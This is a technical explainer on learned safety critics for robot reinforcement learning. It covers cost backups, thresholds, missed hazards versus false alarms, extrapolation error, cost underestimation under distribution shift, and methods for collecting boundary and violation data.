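# Why learned safety critics fail outside their training data, and how to build and test them

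## What a safety critic predicts and how it can be wrong

A safety critic is a learned function that takes a situation and a proposed action and predicts how much harm will follow. Engineers use it mainly in robotics, alongside reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error. This training causes damage. For example, a robot arm learning to plug in a cable will eventually push too hard. If the critic flags the push before the motors carry it out, a more cautious behaviour can take over. But the critic learns from a finite record of accidents and safe runs, and its predictions are often wrong in situations the record did not cover. It may then pass a dangerous action as safe or block a harmless one.

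### The prediction

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a real robot arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering certain keep-out regions on the motherboard. The robot's *state* s is the information it receives at one instant, which consists of two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels and 19 readings that give the gripper's pose and velocity, whether it is open, and the forces and torques on it. An *action* a is the pose the gripper should move to next. The *task policy* (the learned behaviour that pursues the task) turns the state into an action ten times a second for 120 steps. A *cost* c marks harm at each step. Here it is 1 when the arm presses too hard or enters a keep-out region, and 0 otherwise. Other systems use a graded cost, such as the amount of excess force.

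The critic predicts the expected discounted sum of future costs:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\gamma^2 c_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

Here π is the policy that chooses every action after a, so the value depends on both a and the policy that follows it. 𝔼 is an average over the randomness in the world's response and in the policy's choices. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a cost by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1.

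No recording runs on for ever, so engineers train the critic on a one-step relation, the backup. For costs of 0 or 1 it reads

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where c is the cost at the present step, s′ the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. If harm occurs now, c = 1, the second term vanishes and the score is 1. If not, c = 0 and the score is γ times the average score one step later. The factor (1 − c) closes the account at the first violation. This fits the set-up of Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, where an episode stops as soon as the robot breaks a rule, and it keeps the score between 0 and 1. (With graded costs the factor drops out, and the score can grow past 1.)

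For each recorded step, training moves the critic's output at (s, a) towards the right-hand side of the backup. This is called *bootstrapping* because the right-hand side includes the critic's own prediction at s′. An error in that prediction can therefore become an error at s.

### A score, not a probability

Suppose γ = 0.95 and the arm is certain to hit the motherboard in 20 steps, with no damage before then. The backup multiplies by 0.95 twenty times, so the score is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. An action with a 36% chance of doing damage immediately and no chance of doing it later gets the same score. So you can't tell from the score alone how likely harm is or how soon it would come.

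This matters when someone chooses a *threshold*, the critic value at which the system rejects a proposed action. A failure with probability p, n steps ahead, scores pγⁿ, which stays above a threshold ε while n is below ln(ε/p)/ln γ. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen crosses the threshold about 45 steps ahead, and one with a 50% chance crosses it about 31 steps ahead. For the USB arm, 45 steps take four and a half seconds. Shithil and Liu settled on a threshold of 0.65 for that task. If they used a discount of 0.95, a certain failure would cross that threshold only 8 steps ahead, less than a second before impact.

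A discount of 1 removes the ambiguity. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the score is then exactly the probability of a future violation, provided that episodes end at the first one. A smaller discount can only lower the score, as Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) noted in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, so reading a discounted score as a probability underestimates the risk. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with humanoid and flying robots, shows that a suitably chosen limit on discounted cost guarantees a limit on the probability of failure, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ for a task of fixed length.

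Geibel and Wysotzki proposed discounting to keep their learning algorithm from oscillating. Thananjeyan and colleagues found a more practical reason when they plotted their critic over simulated navigation tasks. A larger discount factor spread high scores further out from the obstacles, but too large a factor spread them so far that safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

A designer can also set the look-ahead directly, as a fixed number of steps H. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) estimates the chance that a simulated four-legged robot gets through the next H steps without a terminal failure. A long horizon lets the critic catch a slight foot scuff that leads to a fall several steps later. But it also makes the critic harder to train and can make it too cautious in unfamiliar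 conditions, so choosing H presents the same difficulty as choosing γ.

### Constraint or filter

One use of the critic is inside training. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the policy maximises its expected reward J_r while its expected discounted cost J_c stays within a limit d. The usual method, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states compactly, turns the limit into a price λ:

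$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

A reward critic estimates the first quantity and a safety critic the second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ grows while the policy exceeds its cost budget, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses a constraint of this kind, with a critic that estimates the probability of failure. Because J_c is an average, a policy can stay within its budget and still do something dangerous in a rare state, and the constraint itself does not stop it at that moment.

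The critic can also serve as a filter at run time. The task policy proposes an action, the critic scores it, and if the score exceeds the threshold, a cautious *fallback policy* acts instead. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide such a filter into the fallback policy, a monitor (here the critic) and a rule for intervening. They warn that the simplest rule, a hard switch, can produce erratic motion when the task policy keeps driving the robot back to the edge of the safe region. The fallback policy usually needs training as well. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the critic's score. Shithil and Liu did much the same, but kept their policy's behaviour close to that in 200 recoveries that people had steered by remote control.

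Thananjeyan and colleagues also compared using the critic as a filter with building it into the training objective. Most of the alternatives they tested used the same pretrained critic in the training objective. They measured task successes per rule violation. The filter did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a surgical robot that steered around obstacles by camera, though with only three runs per method. This is decent evidence for filtering. Filtering also makes the critic's errors matter more, because the filter acts on every prediction and an error affects the robot immediately.

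### Safety value functions, where high means safe

Control engineers have their own version of the critic, and its sign is reversed. A *safety value function* comes from reachability analysis, which works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. It scores how far from failure the safest available behaviour would stay. High therefore means safe, whereas a high expected cost means danger. (Ju and colleagues' critic also runs from low for danger to high for safety, so it pays to check the direction before borrowing a threshold from a paper.)

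The starting point is a margin l(s), negative in failed states and zero or more elsewhere. For a robot hand that must not drop things, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, take 0.3 metres minus the distance between object and hand. The value then obeys a backup of its own, which Wang and colleagues give as

$$Q_s(s,a)=\min\left\{\,l(s),\;\max_{a'}Q_s(s',a')\right\}$$

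A minimum replaces the sum, so the result is the worst margin along the way (in metres, for the hand). A maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices, so the function describes the best available behaviour rather than the current behaviour. A negative value means that the robot is "doomed" to fail despite its best efforts (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*). With this function, a filter rejects an action when the value falls *below* the threshold, usually zero or slightly higher.

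Wang and colleagues compute such a function for a small car on a race track. The car can change its speed by at most one metre per second each second, and the safe region shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed increases. Slowing from 1.5 metres per second to the minimum speed of 0.1 takes about 1.1 metres of track, while slowing from 0.5 takes only 12 centimetres. A fast car may therefore have no room to turn away from the wall at a spot where a slow car would be safe.

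The equations of motion are known for that car, but when engineers have to learn the function from data, they usually bring back a discount factor, γ. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the training target (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max Q(s′, a′)}, which blends the present margin l(s) with the future one. If γ is 0.95, the present margin is 0.2 and the best next value is −0.01, the target is 0.0100 − 0.0095 = +0.0005, so a state from which failure is inevitable scores as just barely safe. Even a perfectly trained critic of this kind therefore needs a threshold somewhat above zero.

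### Missed hazards and false alarms

A critic that passes or rejects actions can make two kinds of error, whatever scale its scores use. A *missed hazard* is a dangerous action that it passes, and a *false alarm* is a harmless action that it rejects. On a given set of actions, a stricter threshold can only add rejections, so it never increases missed hazards or reduces false alarms. A laxer threshold does the reverse. If every dangerous action scored worse than every harmless one, some threshold would avoid both errors, but real scores overlap. The choice of threshold also changes how an agent behaves. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an early safety critic called SQRL, a simulated agent takes the long way around two lava pits with a threshold of 0.05 and goes straight between them with a threshold of 0.2.

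How much caution reduces task success varies a great deal. Chuang and colleagues set their robot hand 1,200 goals without a filter and the same 1,200 with one that adds a learned correction to each action. The filter cut drops from 16 to 4 and goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%, so 44 goals were lost for 12 drops avoided. In simulation with a rubber duck, they instead let a safety value function switch to a fallback policy. One setting made a poor trade, reducing drops only from 9.1% to 8.2% while goals reached fell from 92.1% to 79.3%. Moving the threshold reduces one error at the expense of the other, but the critic and the fallback policy determine how good the trade is.

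Accidents can also happen after the critic has detected the hazard. Thananjeyan and colleagues examined what their system was doing when violations occurred and found that, in most tasks, the fallback policy had already taken over. The critic's score had crossed the threshold, but the fallback policy could not return the robot to safety. If we only count accidents, we wrongly attribute these failures to the critic.

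Shithil and Liu measured both errors on the USB task, over whole runs. A critic that gives only a risk score missed 42% of the unsafe runs and raised a false alarm on 19% of the safe ones. With distractor objects in view and the cables in a different layout, those figures rose to 49% and 35%. Their own critic also rejects actions when its epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data) is high. It missed 18% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 14% of safe ones in the original scene, compared with 43% and 9% in the changed scene. All of its deterioration was therefore in missed hazards. Averaging its accuracy on safe and unsafe runs hides most of this, because the average fell only from 84% to 74%.

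### Three sources of distribution shift

The rearranged cables are an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. New surroundings, changed dynamics or a changed policy can all cause such a shift, and each harms the critic's predictions differently.

In new surroundings, the critic has to evaluate unfamiliar states, with different objects, lighting or cable layouts. The physics is the same, and a gentle push is still gentle, but the network has to extrapolate to images unlike those in its training set. Huriot and colleagues expect learned safety values to be less accurate where training data are sparse, and conclude that a fixed threshold is unreliable there.

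When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state can have a different outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues increased the foot friction of a simulated four-legged robot after its first phase of training; Ju and colleagues pushed theirs, added noise to its actions and put it on uneven ground. In such cases, the training data may contain a state thousands of times, each time with a harmless outcome that no longer follows. The critic can therefore be wrong despite plentiful data, and a check that looks only for unfamiliar inputs may miss the error.

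A changed policy produces *policy-induced shift*. As the task policy learns, it reaches states that its earlier versions never reached. If the critic predicts expected costs, the correct score can also change for an old action in an old state, because Q is defined in terms of π. For example, a fast approach to the USB slot may be harmless if a careful policy takes over afterwards, but harmful if a clumsy one does. A safety value function still faces new states, but its correct scores don't change with the task policy because it assumes the best available behaviour throughout. Ju and colleagues note that a working filter causes a shift even if the task policy learns nothing, because the robot executes actions that differ from the ones its policy proposed.

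## How errors arise in states and actions without data

Training fits a critic's scores only at the states and actions in its training data, and its scores everywhere else are a by-product of that fit. Suppose the USB arm's training data contain pushes of up to 5 newtons, all of them harmless. A score curve that stays at zero at every force fits these data, and so does one that climbs steeply after 6 newtons. Both curves have the same training loss, so training loss can't determine which is right. *Data support* (how well the training data represent a given state and action) is good at 3 newtons and absent at 15, so the score at 15 newtons depends on how the network happens to continue the curve.

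### What a network does beyond its data

Aguilar and colleagues tried this with a function whose correct continuation is obvious. In Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, a network learned to predict sin(x) from x for values between −π and π. Its average error there was 0.3% of the function's average size. Between π and 3π it was 155.9%. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as its inputs had an error of 0.3% in both intervals, because in those coordinates the new points coincide with old ones. (It also had the answer among its inputs, so the feat is a modest one.)

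A ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine on the training interval but diverges sharply outside it. Aguilar and colleagues prove that when the noise is much larger than the difference between two such functions, no test on data from inside the interval can reliably tell them apart, including cross-validation and a held-out set. So an engineer who sets aside a tenth of the recordings and finds a small error on them has learned very little about pushes of 15 newtons. The engineer would learn more from some recordings just past the edge of the data, provided the functions diverge quickly there.

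How a network extrapolates beyond its data depends on its design. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) summarises proofs about networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Far from the data in any direction, the output of such a network follows a straight line, and a classifier of this kind can be arbitrarily confident there. If a critic's score is falling at the edge of the data, it may keep falling beyond it.

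With images, the errors may typically be less extreme. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions often drifted towards one constant as inputs became less familiar. That constant was close to the best guess a network could make without using the input. This apparently happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants largely determine the output.

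When a critic is trained on squared error, its best guess without any information from the input is the average training target. If accidents are rare and the targets average 0.03, the critic's prediction for an unfamiliar camera image would drift towards 0.03, which would count as safe under any sensible threshold. This is an inference, since Kang and colleagues tested no safety critics, and the USB experiment supports it only partly. When Shithil and Liu moved the cables, their risk-only critic missed more hazards, which is consistent with the drift, but its false alarms rose even more.

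A record with no accidents is the extreme case. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who stop a robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The recording then ends in a state that is still safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle moments later. Every recorded cost is zero, so a critic that outputs zero everywhere fits the record perfectly.

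### How a wrong score spreads

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a critic assigns where it has little data. Bootstrapping carries these errors into well-covered states. The next action a′ in the backup comes from the policy rather than the dataset, so it may be an action never tried at s′, and the critic's value for it enters the training target however wrong it is.

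Suppose the USB arm passes through s₀, s₁ and s₂ and reaches s₃ without damage. The record contains these three steps many times. At s₃ the old policy always slowed down, but the new one pushes fast, an action that never appears in the record. The correct score for the fast push is 0.80, but the critic gives it 0.10. Because the discount is 0.95 and no damage occurs before s₃, each earlier score is 0.95 times the next one.

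| State and action | In the record? | Correct score | Critic's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₃, fast push | no | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| s₂, recorded action | yes | 0.76 | 0.095 | −0.665 |
| s₁, recorded action | yes | 0.722 | 0.090 | −0.632 |
| s₀, recorded action | yes | 0.686 | 0.086 | −0.600 |

The discount shrinks the error by only 5% per step. A threshold of 0.15 would pass all four actions, though it should reject them. Yet the training loss on the three recorded steps is zero, because each score equals its target. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag s₀ either.

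Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the same process as an inequality over rounds of training:

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

ζₖ is the critic's total error after round k, and δₖ is the gap between its score and its target in that round. Training shrinks δₖ only where there are data. At an untried action, δₖ can stay large, and the second term passes it back to every state that leads there. Kumar and colleagues plotted this spread of error in a small grid world where the task was to reach the bottom-left corner but the recorded behaviour headed for the bottom-right. Ordinary backups carried large errors from rarely visited squares into well-visited ones. When the backup was restricted to actions with reasonable support in the data, the errors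 mostly stayed where they had started.

Fujimoto and colleagues list two sources of extrapolation error besides untried actions, and both can occur where the record has some data. The first is a small sample of a random outcome. If an action does damage 5% of the time and the record contains ten tries, there is a 60% chance that none of them shows damage. The second is a mismatch between the situations in the record and those the new policy encounters. Training weights each situation by how often it occurs in the record, so a situation that was rare under the old policy has little effect on training, even if it comes up constantly under the new one.

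Small errors also build up when the data cover everything. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that along a fixed path, with no discount and a known value at the end, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from there onwards. (With a discount, each later error counts for less. In the table, the whole error at s₀ is 0.95³ × −0.70 = −0.600, and it comes from a step that training never checks.)

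*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) shows the build-up of errors in a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning. The data covered every state and action evenly. The paper compares a critic that bootstraps after every step with one that follows the recorded path for 64 steps before bootstrapping. Their training errors were similar, but the one-step critic had much larger errors in its values, and these grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. However, Xu and colleagues found that following the recorded path for longer adds its own bias whenever the recorded actions differ from what the current policy would do.

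The effect of this build-up depends on whether the errors cancel. Suppose each one-step error has size 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total over a long run is typically about 0.07. If they all have the same sign, the total approaches 1.0, the entire range of the score. A consistent bias is therefore much more damaging than noise of the same size, and choosing actions by their predicted cost introduces such a bias.

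### Why the lowest predicted cost is too low

Suppose ten actions each have a true danger of 0.20, and the critic's estimates are right on average but have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.12, because picking the lowest tends to select an action whose danger the critic has underestimated. With a threshold of 0.15, the system should reject all ten actions, but it would pass one picked at random 16% of the time and the one with the lowest estimate 82% of the time.

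In general, if the estimates are right on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a}\hat{Q}(s,a)\right]\;\le\;\min_{a}Q(s,a)$$

where Q is the true danger and Q̂ the critic's estimate. The size of the gap depends on the number of candidates and on the noise. With two actions in the example, the lowest estimate averages 0.17; with a hundred it averages 0.07. If the noise doubles, ten actions are enough to bring it down to 0.05. The bias is thus worst where data are scarce and estimates are noisy. It is small if one action is much safer than the rest, because noise then rarely changes the choice. An error that all ten actions share also changes nothing about which one wins, so neighbouring actions in a continuous range, whose errors tend to be alike, count for fewer than their number suggests.

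Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. Suppose that, one step earlier, ten equally dangerous actions again all lead to this state. Their correct score is 0.19, but their targets average only about 0.117. Adding fresh noise and choosing the lowest score again brings the estimate down to about 0.04. One step further back, the estimate would be below zero, while the correct score is 0.18. Independent noise at every step is a pessimistic assumption, but the example shows how quickly errors with the same sign can use up a safety margin.

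This can happen in an expected-cost critic even without an explicit minimum in its backup. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that whenever the weight λ on cost is above zero, each update moves the policy towards actions with lower predicted cost, so the policy itself selects for low predictions. A fallback policy that learns to minimise the critic's score selects for them even more directly. The backup in a safety value function takes a maximum, but high values mean safe, so the bias again makes states and actions look safer than they are.

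Most robots choose from a continuous range of actions, and a common way to search it is to follow the critic's gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of doing this with a reward critic. The method that found the actions with the highest predicted values also strayed furthest from the dataset, and its actions performed poorly. A search for low predicted cost can exploit a safety critic's mistakes in the same way, and a better search will find them more reliably.

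### What work on rewards established

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described a similar bias in the opposite direction in 1993. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one whose reward is exaggerated by noise, so its values are too high. For years this was mainly a problem for agents that kept collecting data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that when the dataset is fixed, the action with the most exaggerated value may be one that the dataset doesn't contain.

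Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this is with a simulated one-legged robot. One agent controlled the robot and learned from its experience, while a second learned from the same data without acting. The second did much worse in every trial. Training it on diverse data from a million noisy steps didn't solve the problem. When given a million steps from an expert, it soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem when they used expert data from a simulated running robot. The agent predicted enormous rewards but earned negative ones, and more samples of the same behaviour didn't correct the error.

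Both papers attributed much of the error to bootstrapping. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly on Atari games. They again paired an active agent with a passive one that learned from the same data in the same order, but replaced the passive agent's bootstrapped targets with the active agent's. The passive agent stopped overestimating values, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the main cause is wrong extrapolation from data that contain too few alternative actions, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem.

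Two variations of the experiment support this. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive one did better relative to it. When the game randomly repeated actions, the passive agent gained nothing, presumably because this adds no new choices to the data. Similarly, a robot with noisy motors may produce data that looks varied but still lacks the actions a safety critic needs to learn from.

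In the combination-lock experiment, bootstrapping did the damage by itself, but Park and colleagues had deliberately given their critics complete data and very long tasks. The Atari agents, by contrast, had poor coverage of alternative actions. A safety critic can easily have both problems. If an engineer removed bootstrapping and trained the critic only on complete recorded outcomes, the error at s₃ in the table would no longer travel back to s₀, but the critic would still be wrong about the fast push.

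Extrapolation is dangerous mainly when it goes far beyond the data and nothing checks it. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites DMG, a method that mixes recorded actions with slightly unfamiliar ones in its backups. DMG reduced exaggerated values while preserving the network's ability to generalise.

### Measured underestimates of cost

Costs follow the same mathematics as rewards with the sign reversed, so a cost critic should underestimate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, using two standard methods of constrained reinforcement learning, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO limits how far each update can move the policy while keeping its estimated cost within the budget. PID Lagrangian adjusts the price λ with a type of feedback controller also used in thermostats.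 At points during training, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for various states with the true discounted cost, which they obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both methods' critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across a variety of environments.

Both methods collect new data with the current policy, so the result can't be explained simply by old data. It is stronger evidence that the critics underestimate cost than of why they do. Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the minimisation bias, and their remedy, MICE, raises predicted cost near accidents stored in memory. A critic's lag behind a changing policy is unlikely to cause a persistent underestimate on its own, because a lagging critic would underestimate costs while they are rising and overestimate them while they are falling.

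Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAC-Lag, a method that reuses data from earlier policies. They averaged the true cost over 100 episodes and reported results for two tasks. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit. Policy-induced shift could add to the bias here, since much of the stored data comes from behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

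A cost critic also has less room for error than a reward critic. If a reward critic overrates every action by the same amount, it still ranks the best action first, and the policy improves as before. A cost critic has to estimate the actual value accurately, as Wu and colleagues explain, because training compares its estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 28 and the critic estimates 22. The penalty weight λ should then rise, but it falls, so the next update makes the policy less careful. A run-time filter has the same problem when it compares the critic's estimate with its threshold.

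Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name cost underestimation as a leading reason why methods that reuse old data produce unsafe policies. Their method uses predicted cost to limit how far the agent explores, but they acknowledge that this doesn't effectively control the cost when the critic lacks data, especially early in training.

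### Which errors further experience corrects

Training steers the policy toward actions whose danger the critic underestimates. For example, if a fast push has a high expected reward and the critic scores its danger at 0.10 instead of 0.80, the policy becomes more likely to choose it. An overestimate makes the policy avoid an action, even if the action would have been harmless. Gao and colleagues note that overestimates also spread less. The backup uses the actions that the policy chooses, so the scores of actions it avoids don't enter the targets.

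If the agent keeps collecting data, it will try the actions whose danger it underestimates. Some of them cause harm, and training on the recorded harm raises the critic's danger score for those actions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the equivalent for rewards, where an agent tries an unfamiliar action because it overestimates the reward, and the new data correct the estimate. This is a useful form of exploration for a game-playing agent, but with a robot each correction may require an accident.

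The correction can also be slow. An action that does damage 2% of the time has a 36% chance of causing none in 50 tries, and until the first accident, each new recorded try makes it look safer. Meanwhile, each policy update searches again for low scores and may find a new underestimate elsewhere, which can move the policy further from its original data with every round. This would explain how Gao and colleagues could find persistent underestimates in methods that constantly gathered new experience. On a fixed dataset, no correction happens because the agent cannot try its preferred actions and record the results.

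Overestimates of danger are not corrected in this way. The critic can learn that a supposedly dangerous action is harmless only if the robot tries it, and the policy has learned to avoid it. Ostrovski and colleagues make a similar point about rewards: an agent corrects its underestimate of an action's value only through deliberate exploration. A run-time filter prevents even accidental discoveries, because the robot never tries an action that the filter rejects.

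## Gathering enough unsafe experience

A critic learns where danger begins from recorded failures, but a competent policy rarely fails. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, then 10,000 episodes yield about ten failures. The USB arm runs 120 steps per episode, so about ten of its 1.2 million steps would be harmful. If training draws random batches of 256 steps, only about one batch in 470 contains a failure. A kind of accident that accounts for a tenth of failures has more than a one-in-three chance of never appearing in the data.

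Some agents fail far less often than this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running the trained agent for another 300,000 episodes would add about three falls, which is barely enough to estimate how often it falls and far too few to learn why.

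### Data near the boundary

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall and needs 0.6 metres to stop. The critic scores the danger of starting to brake at a given distance, but the record contains only 0 metres, where the danger is 1, and 1 metre, where it is 0. If the critic draws a straight line between them, it gives 0.5 at half a metre, where a crash is certain, and 0.2 at 0.8 metres, where the car is safe. A threshold of 0.6 misses the first case, and a threshold of 0.1 raises a false alarm on the second. A threshold of 0.4 would get every distance right, but it can't be worked out from the record, even with another thousand runs at 1 metre.

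A few well-placed trials would locate the boundary between crashing and stopping safely. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range tries 0.5 metres (crash), 0.75 (safe), 0.625 (safe) and 0.5625 (crash), which places the boundary between 0.5625 and 0.625 metres. Trials at random distances would take about 30 attempts to narrow it down as far, with about 18 crashes instead of two. A real boundary also moves with speed, steering angle and grip, so an engineer would have to locate it again for every combination.

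If the equations of motion are known, a computer can find the boundary without any crashes. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) does this for a racing car. The method starts from moments when the car touches the edge of the track while moving exactly parallel to it, so that it only just stays on. From each of these moments, it runs the equations backwards, using the controls that do most to keep the car on the track, to find the states that led there. It then shifts these states sideways by up to 10 centimetres to get examples on both sides of the boundary. Training checks the network's safety values against the equations at all these points.

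After 30,000 rounds of training, a small network had a failure rate of 30% with this method and 66% when the boundary points came from uniform sampling. A larger network gained much less (45% instead of 50%), and the gap narrowed as training went on. Uniform sampling also made the safe region too large, so its errors included missed hazards. Dallas and colleagues judged the region against a bigger network trained for longer, because nobody can compute the exact answer for this car. Their results suggest that boundary data mainly save training effort, and that uniform sampling can catch up if points are easy to collect. The advantage may well be larger when each point is a recorded accident. But the method needs equations, and engineers rarely have reliable ones for a gripper pushing a flexible cable.

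### The safety paradox

As training makes a policy safer, the policy produces fewer violations, so its critic has fewer samples of the boundary to learn from. The critic then gets worse, which eventually makes the policy less safe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

Their mathematical argument uses a critic whose correct score in state s is F(s) = 𝔼[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the discounted score for costs of 0 or 1. Suppose someone estimates it by averaging γᴺ over K independent runs that start from s. Yang and colleagues prove that

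$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat F(s)-F(s)|}{F(s)}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

where F̂ is the estimate, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. A safer policy takes longer to fail, so μ rises, γ to the power μ shrinks and the second term grows.

The bound also grows because σ rises. Yang and colleagues define a distance to violation and call one policy safer than another if each of its steps is less likely to reduce that distance. An agent that starts further from violation has to cover more distance before it fails, and each part of that distance adds variation to the total time. Since a safer policy moves to more distant states more often, its time to failure varies more.

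The proof assumes that the time to failure has a finite mean and variance, so the policy must be certain to fail eventually from the state in question. It also assumes that the distance changes by only a limited amount per step, that each step is at least as likely to reduce the distance as not, and that, far from a violation, the time spent on the first stretch is almost unrelated to the time spent on the rest. The result therefore covers only states that lead to failure under the current policy, and only those where the failure is still a long way off. It also concerns averages over complete runs. For critics that learn by bootstrapping, Yang and colleagues argue less formally that the extra variance passes into the training targets.

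A growing upper bound doesn't prove a growing error, because the error can stay far below the bound. A random walk shows the difference between the bound and the error. An agent starts five steps from a cliff, and each step takes it towards the edge with probability p and away from it otherwise. The discount factor is 0.97, and there are ten recorded runs.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 (safer) |
|---|---|---|
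| Average steps before the fall | 6.25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of the steps | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Upper bound on the relative error | 2.2% | 143% |
| Actual relative error (root mean square) | 1.7% | 13% |

The error rises by a factor of about 8 here, while the bound rises by a factor of 65. (Yang and colleagues discuss a similar walk. Their variance formula multiplies by the square of the distance, although the variances of independent stretches add. This exaggerates the growth but doesn't change its direction.) Relative error can also make the problem look worse than it is. A score of 0.02 is 100% too high if the correct score is 0.01, but both would pass any sensible threshold.

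Yang and colleagues also compared the errors of a critic trained on its policy's own data with those of a critic that received extra violations, using four simulated navigation tasks. After training, they collected 100,000 states and checked the critics' scores against what happened next. The errors formed a narrow, symmetrical peak around zero with the extra violations and were much more spread out without them. The paper shows these results as histograms and doesn't give an average error for either critic. This is good evidence that violations improve a critic, but a direct test of the paradox would track one critic's error as its policy became safer.

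### A second policy that seeks violations

The extra violations came from Yang and colleagues' remedy, *feasible dual policy iteration*, which trains a second policy to cause violations while staying close to the task policy. On a map of the navigation tasks, the second policy goes straight through the hazards that the task policy steers around. Whenever the critic rates more than 95% of recent samples as safe, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the total amount of data stays the same.

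The second policy visits dangerous states much more often than the task policy would, so training corrects for this with *importance weights*. Each action that led to a recorded state has a ratio, which is its probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the second policy. The state's weight is the product of these ratios, and it can be tiny. If the task policy was half as likely as the second policy to choose each of the 20 actions before a crash, the crash has a weight of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and practically no effect on training.

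To prevent this, Yang and colleagues limit the *KL divergence* between the two policies, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities, to 5 in both directions. This limit is fairly loose. It still lets a typical weight shrink by a factor of about 150 per action, so a crash at the end of a long approach may get very little weight.

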